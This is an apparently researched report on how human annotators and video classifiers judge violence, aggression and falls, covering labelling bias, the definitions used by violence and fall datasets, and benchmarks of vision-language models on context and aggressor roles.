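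People who lived or worked with children correctly predicted 69 per cent of children's aggressive outcomes, and everyone else predicted 68 per cent. For children's playful outcomes, the figures were 56 per cent and 66 per cent, but the difference was not significant. When viewers missed an aggressive outcome between children, they mostly expected nothing to happen, and only 12 per cent of these errors were predictions of play.

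Experience made a clear difference only with macaques. People who worked with primates predicted 86 per cent of aggressive outcomes and 76 per cent of playful ones, compared with 68 and 54 per cent for everyone else. This may be because most people have met plenty of children but would have to learn a macaque's signals. If so, specialist annotators may be most useful for movements unfamiliar to most people, such as judo throws or traditional dances, although the experiment included neither.

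Dogs were harder to judge, and even people with extensive experience of them recognised only 43 per cent of coming aggression, about the same as everyone else. People were more confident about species they had experience with, but confidence was not related to accuracy for any of the three species. If annotators are similar, giving more weight to the most confident ones would not improve the labels.

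How a question is put also affects how well people judge. Epperlein, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Context and prediction matter for the interpretation of social interactions across species*, divided 92 adults into two groups and showed them the same kinds of clip. One group classified each interaction as aggressive, playful or neutral. The other chose among sentences about what would happen next, such as one individual attacking the other. Overall, the groups did equally well. But when the clip showed aggression between children, only the group predicting the outcome did better than chance. With aggressive dogs, that group did significantly worse than chance, so something in the dogs' behaviour was misleading them.

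A project could get different labels from the same clips by asking "Is this aggressive?" instead of "Is someone about to attack?". Annotators must decide for themselves what counts as aggression, but the project can check whether an attack followed if it has the rest of the footage.

The correct answers in these experiments also depend partly on judgment. Three researchers chose and classified the clips, and other experts who did not know the purpose of the study agreed with them 83 per cent of the time. Those experts did not settle every case, even for the species they study.

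### One shove, two labels

The studies described so far measured how often people are right. Other experiments kept the act as constant as possible and changed who performed it.

In the best-known study, Duncan's *Differential Social Perception and Attribution of Intergroup Violence* (1976), white American undergraduates watched a videotape that they believed was a live discussion in another room. One man gave another an ambiguous shove, and the students classified the behaviour. Duncan varied whether each man was Black or white. The students labelled the shove as more violent when a Black man gave it. They also tended to explain a white man's shove by the situation and a Black man's by his character, so a label for intent would have reflected the same prejudice as a label for the act.

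Different men had to perform the shove, so the movements can't have matched exactly. Duncan's set-up also seems to have had little direct replication, which is a weakness because other researchers rely heavily on the result. Correll, Park and Judd, for example, cite it when discussing the police shooting of Amadou Diallo, where officers had to interpret what he was reaching for.

In the closest early follow-up, *Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions of ambiguously aggressive acts* (Sagar and Schofield, 1980), 40 Black and 40 white sixth-grade boys, aged about 11 or 12, rated various ambiguously aggressive acts. Both groups rated the acts as meaner and more threatening when the person performing them was Black. The white boys were also more inclined to see a threat in acts that involved no physical contact. The bias was not universal, since the boys mostly judged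 an individual's personal characteristics by how he had behaved. Even so, a labelling panel of Black and white annotators would not necessarily cancel out a stereotype that both groups had learned.

Why race has this effect is less certain. Duncan thought that seeing a Black man made people think of violence more readily. An experiment by Srull and Wyer had long provided separate evidence that such thoughts affect judgment. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated a man's ambiguous behaviour about 3 points more hostile, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who had unscrambled mostly neutral ones. A large replication project, published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, found a difference of only 0.08 points in its main analysis of 22 laboratories and 5,610 people. This removes much of the support for Duncan's explanation, but it doesn't refute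 the finding itself, because the project used written stories and didn't vary anyone's race.

### Black uniforms

Clothing can also affect how people judge a foul. In *The Dark Side of Self- and Social Perception*, Frank and Gilovich (1988) first asked 25 people who knew nothing about American football or ice hockey to rate the professional teams' uniforms. The raters found the black uniforms more malevolent, with a median of about 5 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the others.

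The researchers then looked up the teams' penalties. In football, the five teams in black lost more yards to penalties than expected in 16 of the 17 seasons from 1970 to 1986. In hockey, teams in black spent more time in the penalty box than expected in all 16 seasons studied. The Pittsburgh Penguins switched from blue to black in the middle of a season, and their average rose from 8 penalty minutes a game over 44 games in blue to 12 over the remaining 35 in black. A team that moved from blue and gold to red and green showed no such rise.

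These records can't show whether players in black hit harder, which would make the extra penalties correct, or whether referees only think they do, which would make the extra penalties false positives. Frank and Gilovich therefore ran two experiments. One used film they made of people playing football to test whether the uniforms affect referees' judgments, and the other tested whether the uniforms affect the players' own behaviour. They concluded that both explanations were partly right, because black uniforms bias referees and also make players more aggressive.

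The problem with the penalty records applies to any archive of past decisions. A classifier trained on referees' calls or moderators' removals will learn their mistakes along with the real differences in behaviour, and nothing in the archive distinguishes the two.

### Camera position and slow motion

Camera position can change how viewers judge the same behavior. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* compared video from a camera worn by a police officer with video from one mounted in a car. Viewers judged the officer's act as less intentional in the body camera video. Some versions varied how much of the officer was visible, because a body camera normally shows little of the person wearing it.

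In one of the experiments, participants watched one officer break a car window and another shoot a man. Some also learned that the glass had injured a baby in the back seat and that the man was an innocent father of two. Learning about these consequences made no significant difference to how intentional they thought the acts were.

Playback speed could also affect judgments. Slow motion may show more clearly where a blow lands, but it may also make the person striking seem to have had longer to think. It would help to show everyone the clip at normal speed first and record which viewers slowed it down before answering.

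### Agreement and shared bias

Annotator agreement does not reveal errors that people share. Computer animation makes this easy to illustrate because it can give two characters exactly the same shove, which Duncan could not do.

Suppose a company applies the same 100 recorded shoves to a light-skinned character and a dark-skinned one, and two annotators label all 200 clips. Both flag the same 20 clips of the light-skinned character and the same 40 of the dark-skinned one. They never disagree, so Cohen's kappa is 1, its maximum. Yet for at least 20 of the shoves, both annotators flagged only the dark-skinned character, even though the movement was identical.

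Taking the majority label from several annotators corrects individual slips, but it makes the label less reliable when a cue misleads most of them. If five people each have a 70 per cent chance of labelling a clip correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84 per cent of the time. If a misleading cue lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than one person working alone.

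Low agreement is also ambiguous. The men and women in Boulton's study made different kinds of errors, and participants in a play fight knew rules that onlookers did not. A minority label can therefore contain information that the majority label lacks, and deleting it may make the data more consistent but less accurate.

Swapping the characters would show whether skin colour affects the labels, and a company could test clothing, camera position and playback speed in the same way. If the labels in a pair differed, the test would not show which was correct. To work that out, the surveillance researchers could use the rest of the recording, and Smith and his colleagues could ask the children who had been fighting. A generated clip has no later footage unless someone generates it, and no one can ask the character who gave the shove what he meant.

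## How do violence and fall datasets decide what counts as harm?

Most violence datasets count a clip as harmful if it looks like a fight. They rarely record whether the people in it had agreed to fight, were defending themselves or were acting. Researchers use these datasets to train and test classifiers. A classifier learns whatever separates the violent clips from the harmless ones, so what counts as harm depends as much on the choice of harmless clips as on the instructions to annotators. It depends just as much on whether the footage is real or acted, since actors may not move as people do in a real fight.

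### Instructions to annotators

MediaEval, a research competition, has run a violence detection task since 2011 to help parents choose films for their children. Its organisers first used what they called an objective definition: physical violence or an accident that results in injury or pain. That definition includes a painful fall from a ladder but excludes a punch that misses. They later adopted a "subjective" definition, physical violence that one would not let an 8-year-old watch, which depends on an adult's guess about how a scene would affect a child.

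In *VSD2014*, Schedl, Sjöberg and colleagues applied the subjective definition to 31 Hollywood films and 86 YouTube clips. They report that classifiers trained on the more objective definitions typically did worse. One possible reason is that film-makers use music, lighting and screams to tell an audience when to be afraid, whereas pain may not show on screen.

Two groups of annotators, one in China and one in Vietnam, separately labelled all the films and clips. Graduate students, typically single and childless, marked the violent scenes. Senior researchers, typically married with children, then reviewed and merged the results. A panel of senior annotators from six countries settled the borderline cases. Every scene therefore has one agreed label, which doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed beforehand.

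The panel counted failed attempts to kill as violent, along with cartoon violence, attacks on dead people and scenes that show only the aftermath. It did not count pushing between footballers, a car crash that injures nobody, or an attack on a superhuman character whose powers prevent suffering. These rulings don't follow a single principle, because neither dead people nor the superhuman character can suffer, yet the panel counted only the attacks on dead people.

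The panel also ruled that a person fighting alone, or against an invisible opponent, is not violent. Under that rule, a karate form would not count as violent, and neither would any solo punch in HumanML3D, although De Matteis and colleagues treat "a single punch" as violent. Consent plays no part in the definition, so the voluntary bouts in *Fight Club* presumably count. Under these labels, 16 per cent of the film is violent, a slightly smaller share than in *Pirates of the Caribbean*.

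Other projects gave annotators more freedom. For *RWF-2000*, Cheng, Cai and Li (2019) searched YouTube in several languages for surveillance footage and accepted "any form of subjectively identified violent activities", including robbery and explosions. They also describe an earlier collection, UCF-Crime, which covers 13 kinds of "anomaly", including assault and fighting but also arrest, shoplifting and accidents. Footage of a police officer lawfully restraining a suspect therefore falls into the same broad class as footage of a mugging. UCF-Crime may help a security guard decide which screen to watch, but the events it labels as anomalies are not necessarily harmful.

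*Bus Violence* (Ciampi, Foszner and colleagues, 2022) counts snatching an object from a passenger and kicking or tearing the bus's equipment as violence. For *DVD*, Kollias, Senadeera and colleagues (2025) gave four trained annotators a document of several pages with examples of violent events and advice on lookalikes such as handshakes and playful gestures. The older Hockey Fight and Movies Fight collections only divide clips into fights and non-fights. Schedl and colleagues quote earlier researchers, including users of hockey footage, who looked for "scenes containing fights, regardless of context and number of people involved". In *A dataset for automatic violence detection in videos*, which presents the AIRTLab collection, Bianculli, Falcionelli and colleagues (2020) avoided much of the interpretation by telling actors which actions to perform.

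| Dataset | Harmful class | Harmless class | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey Fight | Fights between players | Other moments in hockey games | Real |
| Movies Fight | Fights in films | Clips from general action datasets | Acted fights, other sources for the rest |
| VSD2014 | Physical violence unsuitable for an 8-year-old | The rest of the films and web videos | Mostly acted |
| UCF-Crime | 13 kinds of anomaly | Surveillance video without them | Real |
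| RWF-2000 | Anything the annotators considered violent | Other surveillance clips | Real |
| AIRTLab | Punches, kicks, chokes, simulated weapon attacks | Hugs, greetings, high fives, jumps | Acted |
| Bus Violence | Fights, robbery, damage to the bus | Sitting, standing, walking | Acted |
| DVD | Violent events described in a written guide | Other frames of the same videos | Real |

### Scoring well without recognising harm

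Movies Fight has 100 fights and 100 non-fights. The fights come from action films and the non-fights from public datasets for recognising everyday actions (Tirupattur, *Violence Detection in Videos*, 2016). A classifier could therefore tell them apart by detecting cinema lighting, a moving camera or a film studio's colour processing. Such a classifier would mislabel a love scene from the same film as a fight, but the test contains no such scene. Most recent studies score 100 per cent on Movies Fight, according to *Deep learning for automatic violence detection* (Sernani, Falcionelli and colleagues, 2021), but that score can't show whether the classifiers recognise fighting or only film footage.

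Even when all the clips come from the same source, harmless clips that are easy to classify can hide a detector's serious weakness. Suppose a test has 100 assaults and 100 harmless clips, of which 90 show people walking and ten show hugs. A detector that flags any quick contact between two bodies gets all the assaults and all the walkers right. Its accuracy is 95 per cent ((100 + 90) ÷ 200), although it is wrong about every hug. If all 100 harmless clips were hugs, the same detector would score 50 per cent, no better than random guessing.

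Hockey Fight is better designed in this respect, because its 500 fights and 500 non-fights all come from professional games, with similar clothes and ice. However, Kollias and colleagues point out that the fighting almost fills the frame. If the television director zooms in whenever a fight begins, a classifier can learn to recognise the close-up.

The same methods do much worse on more varied footage. In *Handcrafted vs. Learned Features for Automatically Detecting Violence in Surveillance Footage*, da Silva and Pereira tested two ways of describing video frames, one designed by people and one learned by a neural network. The designed method scored 89.6 per cent on Hockey Fight but 65.4 per cent on RWF-2000, where it flagged 34.8 per cent of the harmless clips as violent. The learned method fell from 88.4 to 72.8 per cent and flagged 21.2 per cent of the harmless clips in RWF-2000.

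RWF-2000 has 2,000 five-second clips, half of them violent, cut from about 1,000 longer recordings. Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid putting clips from the same recording in both the training and test sets, because a classifier could otherwise recognise the street rather than the violence. They then compared the clips' colours and checked the most similar clips by hand.

Their own classifier scored 84.5 per cent from colour frames alone, 75.5 per cent from optical flow alone (a map of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next), and 87.25 per cent from both. This suggests that much of the useful information was in how the scene looked, although a sequence of colour frames also shows movement, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate appearance from movement.

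Combat sports are handled differently across these datasets. Kollias and colleagues describe Movies Fight as mostly boxing, which would put the sport, or its imitation in films, in the violent class. UCF-101, a general dataset of 101 human actions, includes combat sports without labelling them as harmful or harmless. Atto (2019), in *Violent Scene Dataset (3 categories)*, adds some of those sports to violent and non-violent scenes from MediaEval and the company Technicolor. Researchers can use the combined dataset with two classes or three.

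The third class lets a classifier learn that boxing differs from both street fights and peaceful activities such as picnics. With only two classes, someone has to decide which one boxing belongs in. A third class still doesn't help classify an attack on a stranger by a trained boxer.

### Hugs, high fives and false positives

Bianculli and colleagues built the AIRTLab dataset after earlier detectors had mistaken rapid, friendly movements for violence. It has 350 clips, 230 violent and 120 non-violent, averaging 5.6 seconds. Two cameras filmed every performance, so the clips show 115 violent performances and 60 non-violent ones. Groups of two to four amateur actors performed them all in the same room, so a detector can't use the setting to tell violent clips from non-violent ones.

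The violent clips contain 23 punches, 21 kicks, 22 pushes, 18 slaps and 13 chokes, as well as general fights and pretend attacks in which actors used a plastic knife, a toy gun and a wooden cane covered in bubble wrap. The harmless class consists of hard negatives, movements that are fast or involve contact, such as hugging, clapping and celebrating. The published list of actions includes 33 greetings, 16 hugs, 15 hand gestures, ten jumps, six high fives and three handshakes.

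All the actors gave written consent, and nobody tried to hurt anyone. The 230 "violent" labels are therefore wrong about what happened in the room and make sense only as descriptions of what the clips depict. A classifier trained on them learns to flag staged violence, which is useful for keeping violent scenes from children but not for a system that should treat stunt work as harmless.

Sernani and colleagues tested three main models. Two used C3D, a network already trained to recognise sports, which captures movement by analysing several frames together. One of these passed C3D's output to a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two classes, and the other passed it to newly trained network layers. The third model, a ConvLSTM, carries information from one frame to the next and was trained only on the new clips.

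The researchers divided the videos into pieces of 16 frames, each lasting about half a second. They trained the models on 80 per cent of the pieces, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with five random divisions. Each test had 232 harmless pieces and 476 violent ones. The published percentages give these totals over the five tests:

| Model | Harmless pieces flagged, of 1,160 | Violent pieces missed, of 2,380 |
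|---|---:|---:|
| C3D with support vector machine | 68 (5.9%) | 70 (2.9%) |
| C3D with new layers | 103 (8.9%) | 52 (2.2%) |
| ConvLSTM | 60 (5.2%) | 41 (1.7%) |

The three models' average accuracy was 96.1, 95.6 and 97.2 per cent. Sernani and colleagues conclude that most of the errors were false positives, which is true of the second and third models, but the first made almost equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Its false positive rate is higher than its false negative rate only because there were about half as many harmless pieces as violent ones. In the worst test, the second model flagged 28 of the 232 harmless pieces as violent and missed six of the 476 violent ones.

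The team also tested ten combinations of a still-image network and a component that links the frames. The best flagged 7 per cent of the harmless pieces as violent, and the others flagged between 8 and 100 per cent. Three combinations labelled every piece violent but were still 67 per cent accurate, because about two-thirds of the pieces were violent.

The hard negatives seem to make the test harder. C3D with the support vector machine flagged 5.9 per cent of harmless pieces in AIRTLab, compared with 2.1 per cent in Hockey Fight and 0.9 per cent in a collection of crowd scenes. The datasets differ in other ways too, so hugs and high fives may not explain the whole gap. The published scores also combine all the harmless actions, so they don't show whether the models misclassified hugs or jumping more often.

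The error rates would probably be higher on new footage, because the researchers divided the pieces at random. Half a second of a hug could be in the training set while the next half-second was in the test set, and the other camera's footage of the same hug could be in either set. A fairer test would keep all footage of each performance, or better still of each actor, in the same set.

Even the published error rates could cause problems in practice. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 6,750 segments of 16 frames. If a detector wrongly flags 5.9 per cent of them, an hour of harmless footage as difficult as AIRTLab's produces about 400 false alarms. Sernani and colleagues suggest raising an alarm only after several consecutive segments look violent, which would remove isolated mistakes but might also miss a single punch.

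AIRTLab's harmless clips also leave out the actions that look most like violence, such as sparring, self-defence lessons, play fights and deliberately missed punches. A model could therefore score perfectly on AIRTLab and still flag every boxing class as violent. The clips do include hugs and high fives, but a hug resembles a choke only in its closeness, and a high five resembles a slap only in its speed.

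### On the bus

Ciampi and colleagues tested how well violence detectors work in a setting they were not trained on. Three cameras recorded ten actors for three hours on a moving bus, with the actors occasionally changing clothes. The researchers cut the footage into clips of at most 48 frames, or about two seconds. Three annotators sorted the clips, and two independent experts then removed mislabeled ones. The final set has 700 violent clips and 700 in which passengers only sit, stand or walk.

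The researchers trained six kinds of network on each of three existing datasets and tested them on clips from the bus. Each network received either colour frames or the differences between successive frames, which emphasise movement. The best average accuracy was 76 per cent, from SlowFast, a network that uses a few frames to identify what is in the scene and many to follow fast motion. It had trained on Surveillance Camera Fight, a collection of only 300 videos. When it used frame differences, it flagged 4 per cent of the harmless clips as violent but missed 44 per cent of the violent ones.

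Networks trained on the much larger RWF-2000 did worse. Their accuracy ranged from 50 to 59 per cent, when a detector that never flagged anything would score 50 per cent, and they missed between 83 and 99 per cent of the violence. Their false alarm rates were below 3 per cent, but false alarms were easy to avoid because the harmless passengers were only sitting, standing or walking.

Part of the trouble may be the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. The version of SlowFast trained on RWF-2000 with colour frames missed 83 per cent of the violent clips. Yet it would score a randomly chosen violent clip higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 78 per cent of the time. A lower threshold would catch more of the violence, but choosing it sensibly would require labelled footage from the bus.

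Ciampi and colleagues blame changing light, awkward camera angles and poor picture quality. The change of definition may also matter, since a model trained to recognise fights may not flag a passenger who tears a seat. But the change of definition can't fully explain the result, because the dataset that transferred best was also about fights.

### Real footage without the doubtful cases

Kollias and colleagues criticise earlier collections for relying on acted scenes, short clips and a single label for each video. Their DVD dataset contains 500 YouTube videos, each 15 seconds to 20 minutes long, totalling 2.7 million frames. Every video has both violent and harmless frames, which makes it much harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising a video's source. The harmless frames include hugs, high fives, cheering crowds and people running away.

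The annotators watched each video to the end before labelling any of it, so they knew how every argument turned out. They labelled a few extra frames at the start and end of each event as violent, so some frames have a violent label before anyone has thrown a punch. They also counted brief pauses as violent if people remained in an aggressive position, but not longer breaks in which the situation calmed down.

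The team removed videos that looked heavily staged or in which the violence was unclear. The four annotators checked one another's work, and the researchers then kept only annotations that at least three of them supported. These steps should make the labels more consistent, but they also remove many of the cases a harm classifier most needs to handle. Performance on the remaining footage is little evidence of how a system would handle stage fights, and it probably overstates how well the system would handle an ambiguous shove.

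DVD's annotators recorded some context for each frame, including the number of people, the type of event, the kind of camera, whether the scene was indoors, and whether any sound belonged to the event. They also wrote a short description of the event, such as an armed robbery at a petrol station. The event types distinguish a bar fight from an arrest, but a bar fight can be an assault, self-defence or a fight both people wanted. The search terms included self-defence incidents, so a person who fights back can appear in a violent frame along with the attacker.

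### Falls

Unlike violence datasets, fall datasets are mostly meant for systems that summon help when an older person falls at home. Their harmless class usually consists of everyday activities such as walking, sitting down and lying on a bed. Annotators don't need to decide whether anyone was at fault for the fall. NTU RGB+D, a large collection of acted movements recorded with depth cameras, lists falling among medical conditions, along with headache and back pain.

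Asking frail people to fall on purpose would be dangerous, so researchers usually use young volunteers and mats. For SisFall, a 2017 dataset from wearable sensors, Sucerquia, López and Vargas-Bonilla recorded 23 young adults acting out 15 kinds of fall. The older participants performed only everyday activities, except for a 60-year-old judo expert, who also did the falls. Judo players train to fall safely, so the expert could do this at less risk but is a poor substitute for someone who falls by accident.

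If nearly all the falls in a dataset come from young people and much of the ordinary movement comes from older people, a classifier can use signs of age to distinguish falls from ordinary movement. SisFall's young volunteers also performed everyday activities, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Detectors that do well on acted falls can miss many real ones. In 2012, Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published fall-detection methods on sensor recordings of 29 real falls. On average, the methods detected 57 per cent of them, a much lower rate than on simulated falls. The sample was small, but it contained the kind of fall the detectors were meant to catch.

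Real falls may have different causes from those that volunteers act out. Robinovitch and colleagues (2013) studied video of 227 falls by 130 residents of two Canadian care homes. The most common cause was incorrect weight shifting, which accounted for 41 per cent of falls. Trips and stumbles caused 21 per cent. Slips caused only 3 per cent, so a volunteer who imitates slipping on ice would represent few of the falls in those homes.

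Labels in accident datasets record intention instead. For *Oops!* (2020), Epstein, Chen and Vondrick collected 20,338 videos from online fail compilations, and annotators marked the moment when an action stopped going as intended. A skateboarder's approach comes before the mark and the crash after it, so the same person and place appear on both sides. This avoids the problem in Movies Fight, but the label still doesn't measure harm, since dropping a cake is an accident that injures nobody and a deliberate jump can break an ankle.

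A stunt performer who drops backwards onto a hidden mat would probably trigger a fall detector, since the body descends quickly and ends up lying down. Under the rule in *Oops!*, the same drop is not an accident unless the performer misses the mat. A dancer's controlled descent to the floor raises the same conflict. Wrestling throws are harder to label, because one person intends the fall and the other tries to prevent it. If a clip can have only one label, annotators need a rule about whose intention counts.

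## Do current video models take the setting into account?

Published tests suggest that current video models take the setting into account only partly. Vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text, are good at recognising that people are fighting. They are worse at working out who attacked whom, and some often mistake harmless behaviour for aggression. It is less clear whether they would label a punch differently in a boxing ring, because the main tests with fights don't vary the setting while keeping the fight the same. Tests in which the right answer depends on the setting mostly cover other activities, such as running, parking and climbing.

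### Fighting and dancing in the same street

In *Assessing Situational and Spatial Awareness of VLMs with Synthetically Generated Video*, Benschop, Dauwels and van Gemert (2026) built pairs of four-second animated clips designed to differ in only one respect. Each clip shows two computer-generated characters, placed face to face and moved by ready-made animations. In one clip of each pair the characters fight, and in the other they dance or stand idle. The researchers used three camera positions in a city street, a zoomed-in view and a second outdoor location, and made 40 clips of each kind.

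The test covered four small open models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma3-4B, NVILA-8B-Video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and VideoLLaMA3-7B. Each model had instructions to answer "Anomaly" for punching, striking or grappling and "Normal" for dancing, waving or standing. NVILA and VideoLLaMA3 reliably separated fighting from dancing. Gemma flagged too many harmless clips, and Qwen labeled too many fights normal. Some of Gemma's errors may have nothing to do with the video, because its answers were often so short that the program converting them into labels had to guess.

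Two of the models Benschop and colleagues tested could tell a fight from a dance, so their description of performance as only slightly above chance across the tasks understates what those two could do. The near-chance figures they publish come from a different task, in which the models had to decide whether one character was following another in exactly the same direction or walking at a 30-degree angle. Scores ranged from 48.8 to 57.3 per cent, and guessing would give 50. In a third task, the models had to say whether the attacker was on the left or the right. They made fewer mistakes when the characters wore red and blue, so part of their trouble was with the words "left" and "right".

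These clip pairs don't test the effect of setting, because both clips in a pair show the same street. To test it, an experiment would place the same fight animation in a street, a boxing ring and a film set, and check whether the model's answer changed. The instructions would also have to change, because every punch counts as an anomaly under the current ones, so "Anomaly" would be the correct answer in all three settings.

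Models can now flag violence with few errors on some datasets. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) measured F1 on 799 test clips from XD-Violence. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the violence and raises few false alarms. A single model that received the picture and sound scored 0.968, and a language model that read text descriptions of the same clips scored 0.967. However, these scores only measure agreement with the dataset's definition of violence.

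### Who attacked whom

A moderator often needs to know more than whether a fight is happening. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,683 short clips from social media, UCF-Crime and RWF-2000, of which 2,234 show aggression. Annotators recorded the action, the place, and who was the aggressor, the victim or a bystander. The researchers turned these notes into 15,004 multiple-choice questions at three levels. Basic questions ask for one fact, such as who the victim is, compound questions link two facts, and detailed questions ask who did what to whom. Some wrong options swap the aggressor and the victim.

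Across 17 models and variants, average accuracy was 44.1 per cent on basic questions, 35.5 per cent on compound ones and 27.3 per cent on detailed ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had the best overall score, 47.0 per cent. GPT 5.1, the only closed commercial model in the comparison, scored 41.3 per cent. A group of 34 people answered 170 of the questions between them and scored 83.5 per cent. The results do not cover the strongest models available, as OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by April 2026.

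The number of frames also affected the scores. Qwen3-VL-8B received eight frames in the main test. It scored 51.3 per cent with 16 frames and 40.9 per cent with only the middle frame. It could therefore get most of its score from a single still image, which shows people's clothes and surroundings but not the movement of a punch.

The models often mislabelled people near the action as aggressors. On average, they did this to 37 per cent of victims and 32 per cent of bystanders. They correctly identified 51 per cent of female victims and 40 per cent of male victims, but were about equally good at identifying male and female aggressors. This could mean that the models associate being a victim with being a woman, but the men and women may also have appeared in different kinds of clip.

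Baker and colleagues asked four of the models to describe whether the behaviour in a clip was socially appropriate. Their answers show how a high detection rate can hide a large number of false positives:

| Model | Aggressive clips judged correctly | Harmless clips judged correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8% | 40.9% |
| InternVL3-9B | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 78.2% | 60.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.0% | 65.5% |

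Qwen3-VL-8B and Ovis2.5-9B are almost equally good at telling aggressive clips from harmless ones (*d′* is 1.04 for Qwen and 1.06 for Ovis). Qwen appears much better at spotting aggression because it flags clips more readily. If 100 of every 1,000 clips on a website were aggressive, Qwen would flag about 90 of them, along with 532 of the 900 harmless ones.

The wording of the question may matter, as it did for the people who watched children and dogs. On the multiple-choice questions, which could include an option for no aggression, most models did better on harmless clips than on aggressive ones. The two kinds of question differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the extra option caused the difference in results.

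This benchmark comes closest to testing the setting with questions that ask for both the action and the place. Twelve of the 17 models and variants did worse on these than on questions about the action alone, and their average score dropped from 38.6 per cent to 32.3. The other five did slightly better. Two facts are usually harder to get right than one, so the lower scores don't show that the place misled the models. None of these questions asked whether the place made the action acceptable.

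Baker and colleagues also gave the models a procedure for assigning roles. A model first decides whether each person is in a physical interaction, then labels whoever initiates it the aggressor, whoever receives it the victim, and everyone else a bystander. The procedure raised the average score of six models from 42.5 to 45.3 per cent, although GPT 5.1 did slightly worse. However, each person can have only one role, so no label fits two boxers who both throw and take punches. Someone who hits back in self-defence would be hard to classify for the same reason.

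### Climbing, shooting and falling down

*CueBench* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) includes context in its labels. It describes what happens in 2,950 YouTube videos as triplets of an event, a scene and any relevant attributes. For example, crossing a road is normal at a zebra crossing on a green light but an anomaly when jaywalking, and climbing a cliff is normal with safety gear but abnormal without it.

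The benchmark has 32 types of event. Fourteen, such as climbing, smoking, drinking alcohol and shooting a gun, are conditional, meaning that the label depends on the scene and attributes. The other 18 are absolute, and Yu and colleagues treat them as anomalies in every scene. They include explosions, theft, vandalism, brawls and falling down.

Firing a gun can therefore count as normal, but falling down cannot. For a stunt fall, the triplet could record the film set and the crash mat, but neither would change the label. This rule may be sensible for a system that monitors older people, but it is poorly suited to stunts, dance and judo practice.

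The rule is defensible if "falling down" means an accident and a stunt is a different event, but the annotator must then decide whether the fall was deliberate before choosing the event, and the triplet no longer shows how the context led to the label. "Brawl" works in a similar way, since few people would use the word for a refereed boxing match. Treating falls as conditional, with attributes such as "rehearsed", "onto a mat" or "after a push", would fix this for falls.

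Yu and colleagues tested ten existing models, including Gemini-1.5-flash and Qwen2.5-VL, and one of their own, CUE-R1. Ten of the 11 were better at naming the scene than the event or the attributes. On a 100-point measure of how closely an answer's meaning matched the correct one, Gemini scored 59.9 for scenes, 38.4 for events and 19.6 for attributes. Scenes may be easier to name, since "road" fits many videos, and Gemini's attribute answers often did not follow the required format. Still, a system that recognises a cliff but misses the rope will give the wrong label.

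When the models had to identify whole triplets and sort the anomalies from the normal cases, Gemini scored 39.3 on the same measure, and CUE-R1, which was trained on other videos from the benchmark, scored 67.7. These scores look worse than they are because the formula divides by the number of answers times the number of correct triplets, so a model that perfectly names both triplets in a video gets only 50. The models are also old, and newer ones might do much better.

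The imbalance of examples is a more lasting problem. Of the 1,443 distinct triplets, 1,249 are anomalies, so labelling every triplet an anomaly would be right 87 per cent of the time. A test meant to keep sport and dance from being mislabelled would need far more normal examples, including hard negatives.

### The same activity in a different place

Mishra and colleagues proved that a detector can't separate two scenes with identical representations. They also tested detectors on 1,026 real photographs of 15 subjects in suitable and unsuitable places. The subjects include runners, parked cars and children playing, but no one fighting.

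The results are given as AUC, the percentage chance that a model gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal picture, so guessing would score 50. CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with captions, scored 41.2. Among small general-purpose models, InternVL-1B scored 44.5 and Qwen2-VL-2B, from 2024, scored 73.1. The team's own system, CC-CLIP, scored 80.2 after training on synthetic pictures of the same subjects.

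CC-CLIP represents the subject, the setting and the whole picture separately, then combines them. It scored 63.2 with only the subject and 58.9 with only the setting, so its advantage came from combining them. A system would need to do the same to treat a punch in a ring differently from a punch on a pavement. CC-CLIP did better with objects than with some human activities, scoring 96.2 for shopping carts and 70.5 for people running.

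Small changes in the wording of the question affected the general models' scores. When Mishra and colleagues asked how typical or expected a scene appeared instead of how normal it was, Qwen2-VL's score fell from 73.1 to 69.5, while InternVL's rose from 44.5 to 52.2. CC-CLIP wrongly flagged a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle, although people do camp that way. Mishra and colleagues think it treated an unfamiliar combination as an unsuitable one. A similar system might flag a traditional dance because its training data included few examples.

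Some rules apply only to a particular place and can't be learned from general knowledge. Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, illustrate this with a boxing event where a fight in the ring is normal but a fight in the audience is not. A model that labelled the whole video "boxing match" and relaxed its rules would treat both fights as normal. To distinguish them, a model must identify where in the frame each fight is.

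The boxing event is only an illustration. In their experiment, Mumcu and colleagues compared performance on UCF-Crime, which covers many places, and Street Scene, which shows a single street. The anomalies in Street Scene include jaywalking and illegal parking, but not fighting. Three methods that rely on the general knowledge of pretrained models had AUCs of 80 to 85 per cent on UCF-Crime but only 49 to 56 per cent on Street Scene. Two other methods, first trained on footage of normal activity in the street, both had AUCs of 67 per cent on Street Scene.

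A fourth general method, VERA, went from 86 per cent to zero. It labelled every frame normal, even though its training had included all the anomalous videos in the test. The zero means that VERA found nothing, not that it did worse than guessing, because a detector that gives every frame the same score has an AUC of 50 per cent under the usual way of counting ties.

The setting may not explain all of the fall in the other scores. The figures for UCF-Crime come from each method's own publication, while Mumcu and colleagues ran the general methods on Street Scene themselves. A badly parked car is also harder to notice than an explosion. But a model that has never been shown the street can't determine where parking is allowed unless a sign is visible or someone supplies the rule. A martial arts school has similar local rules, such as whether students may strike the head.

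### What the clip leaves out

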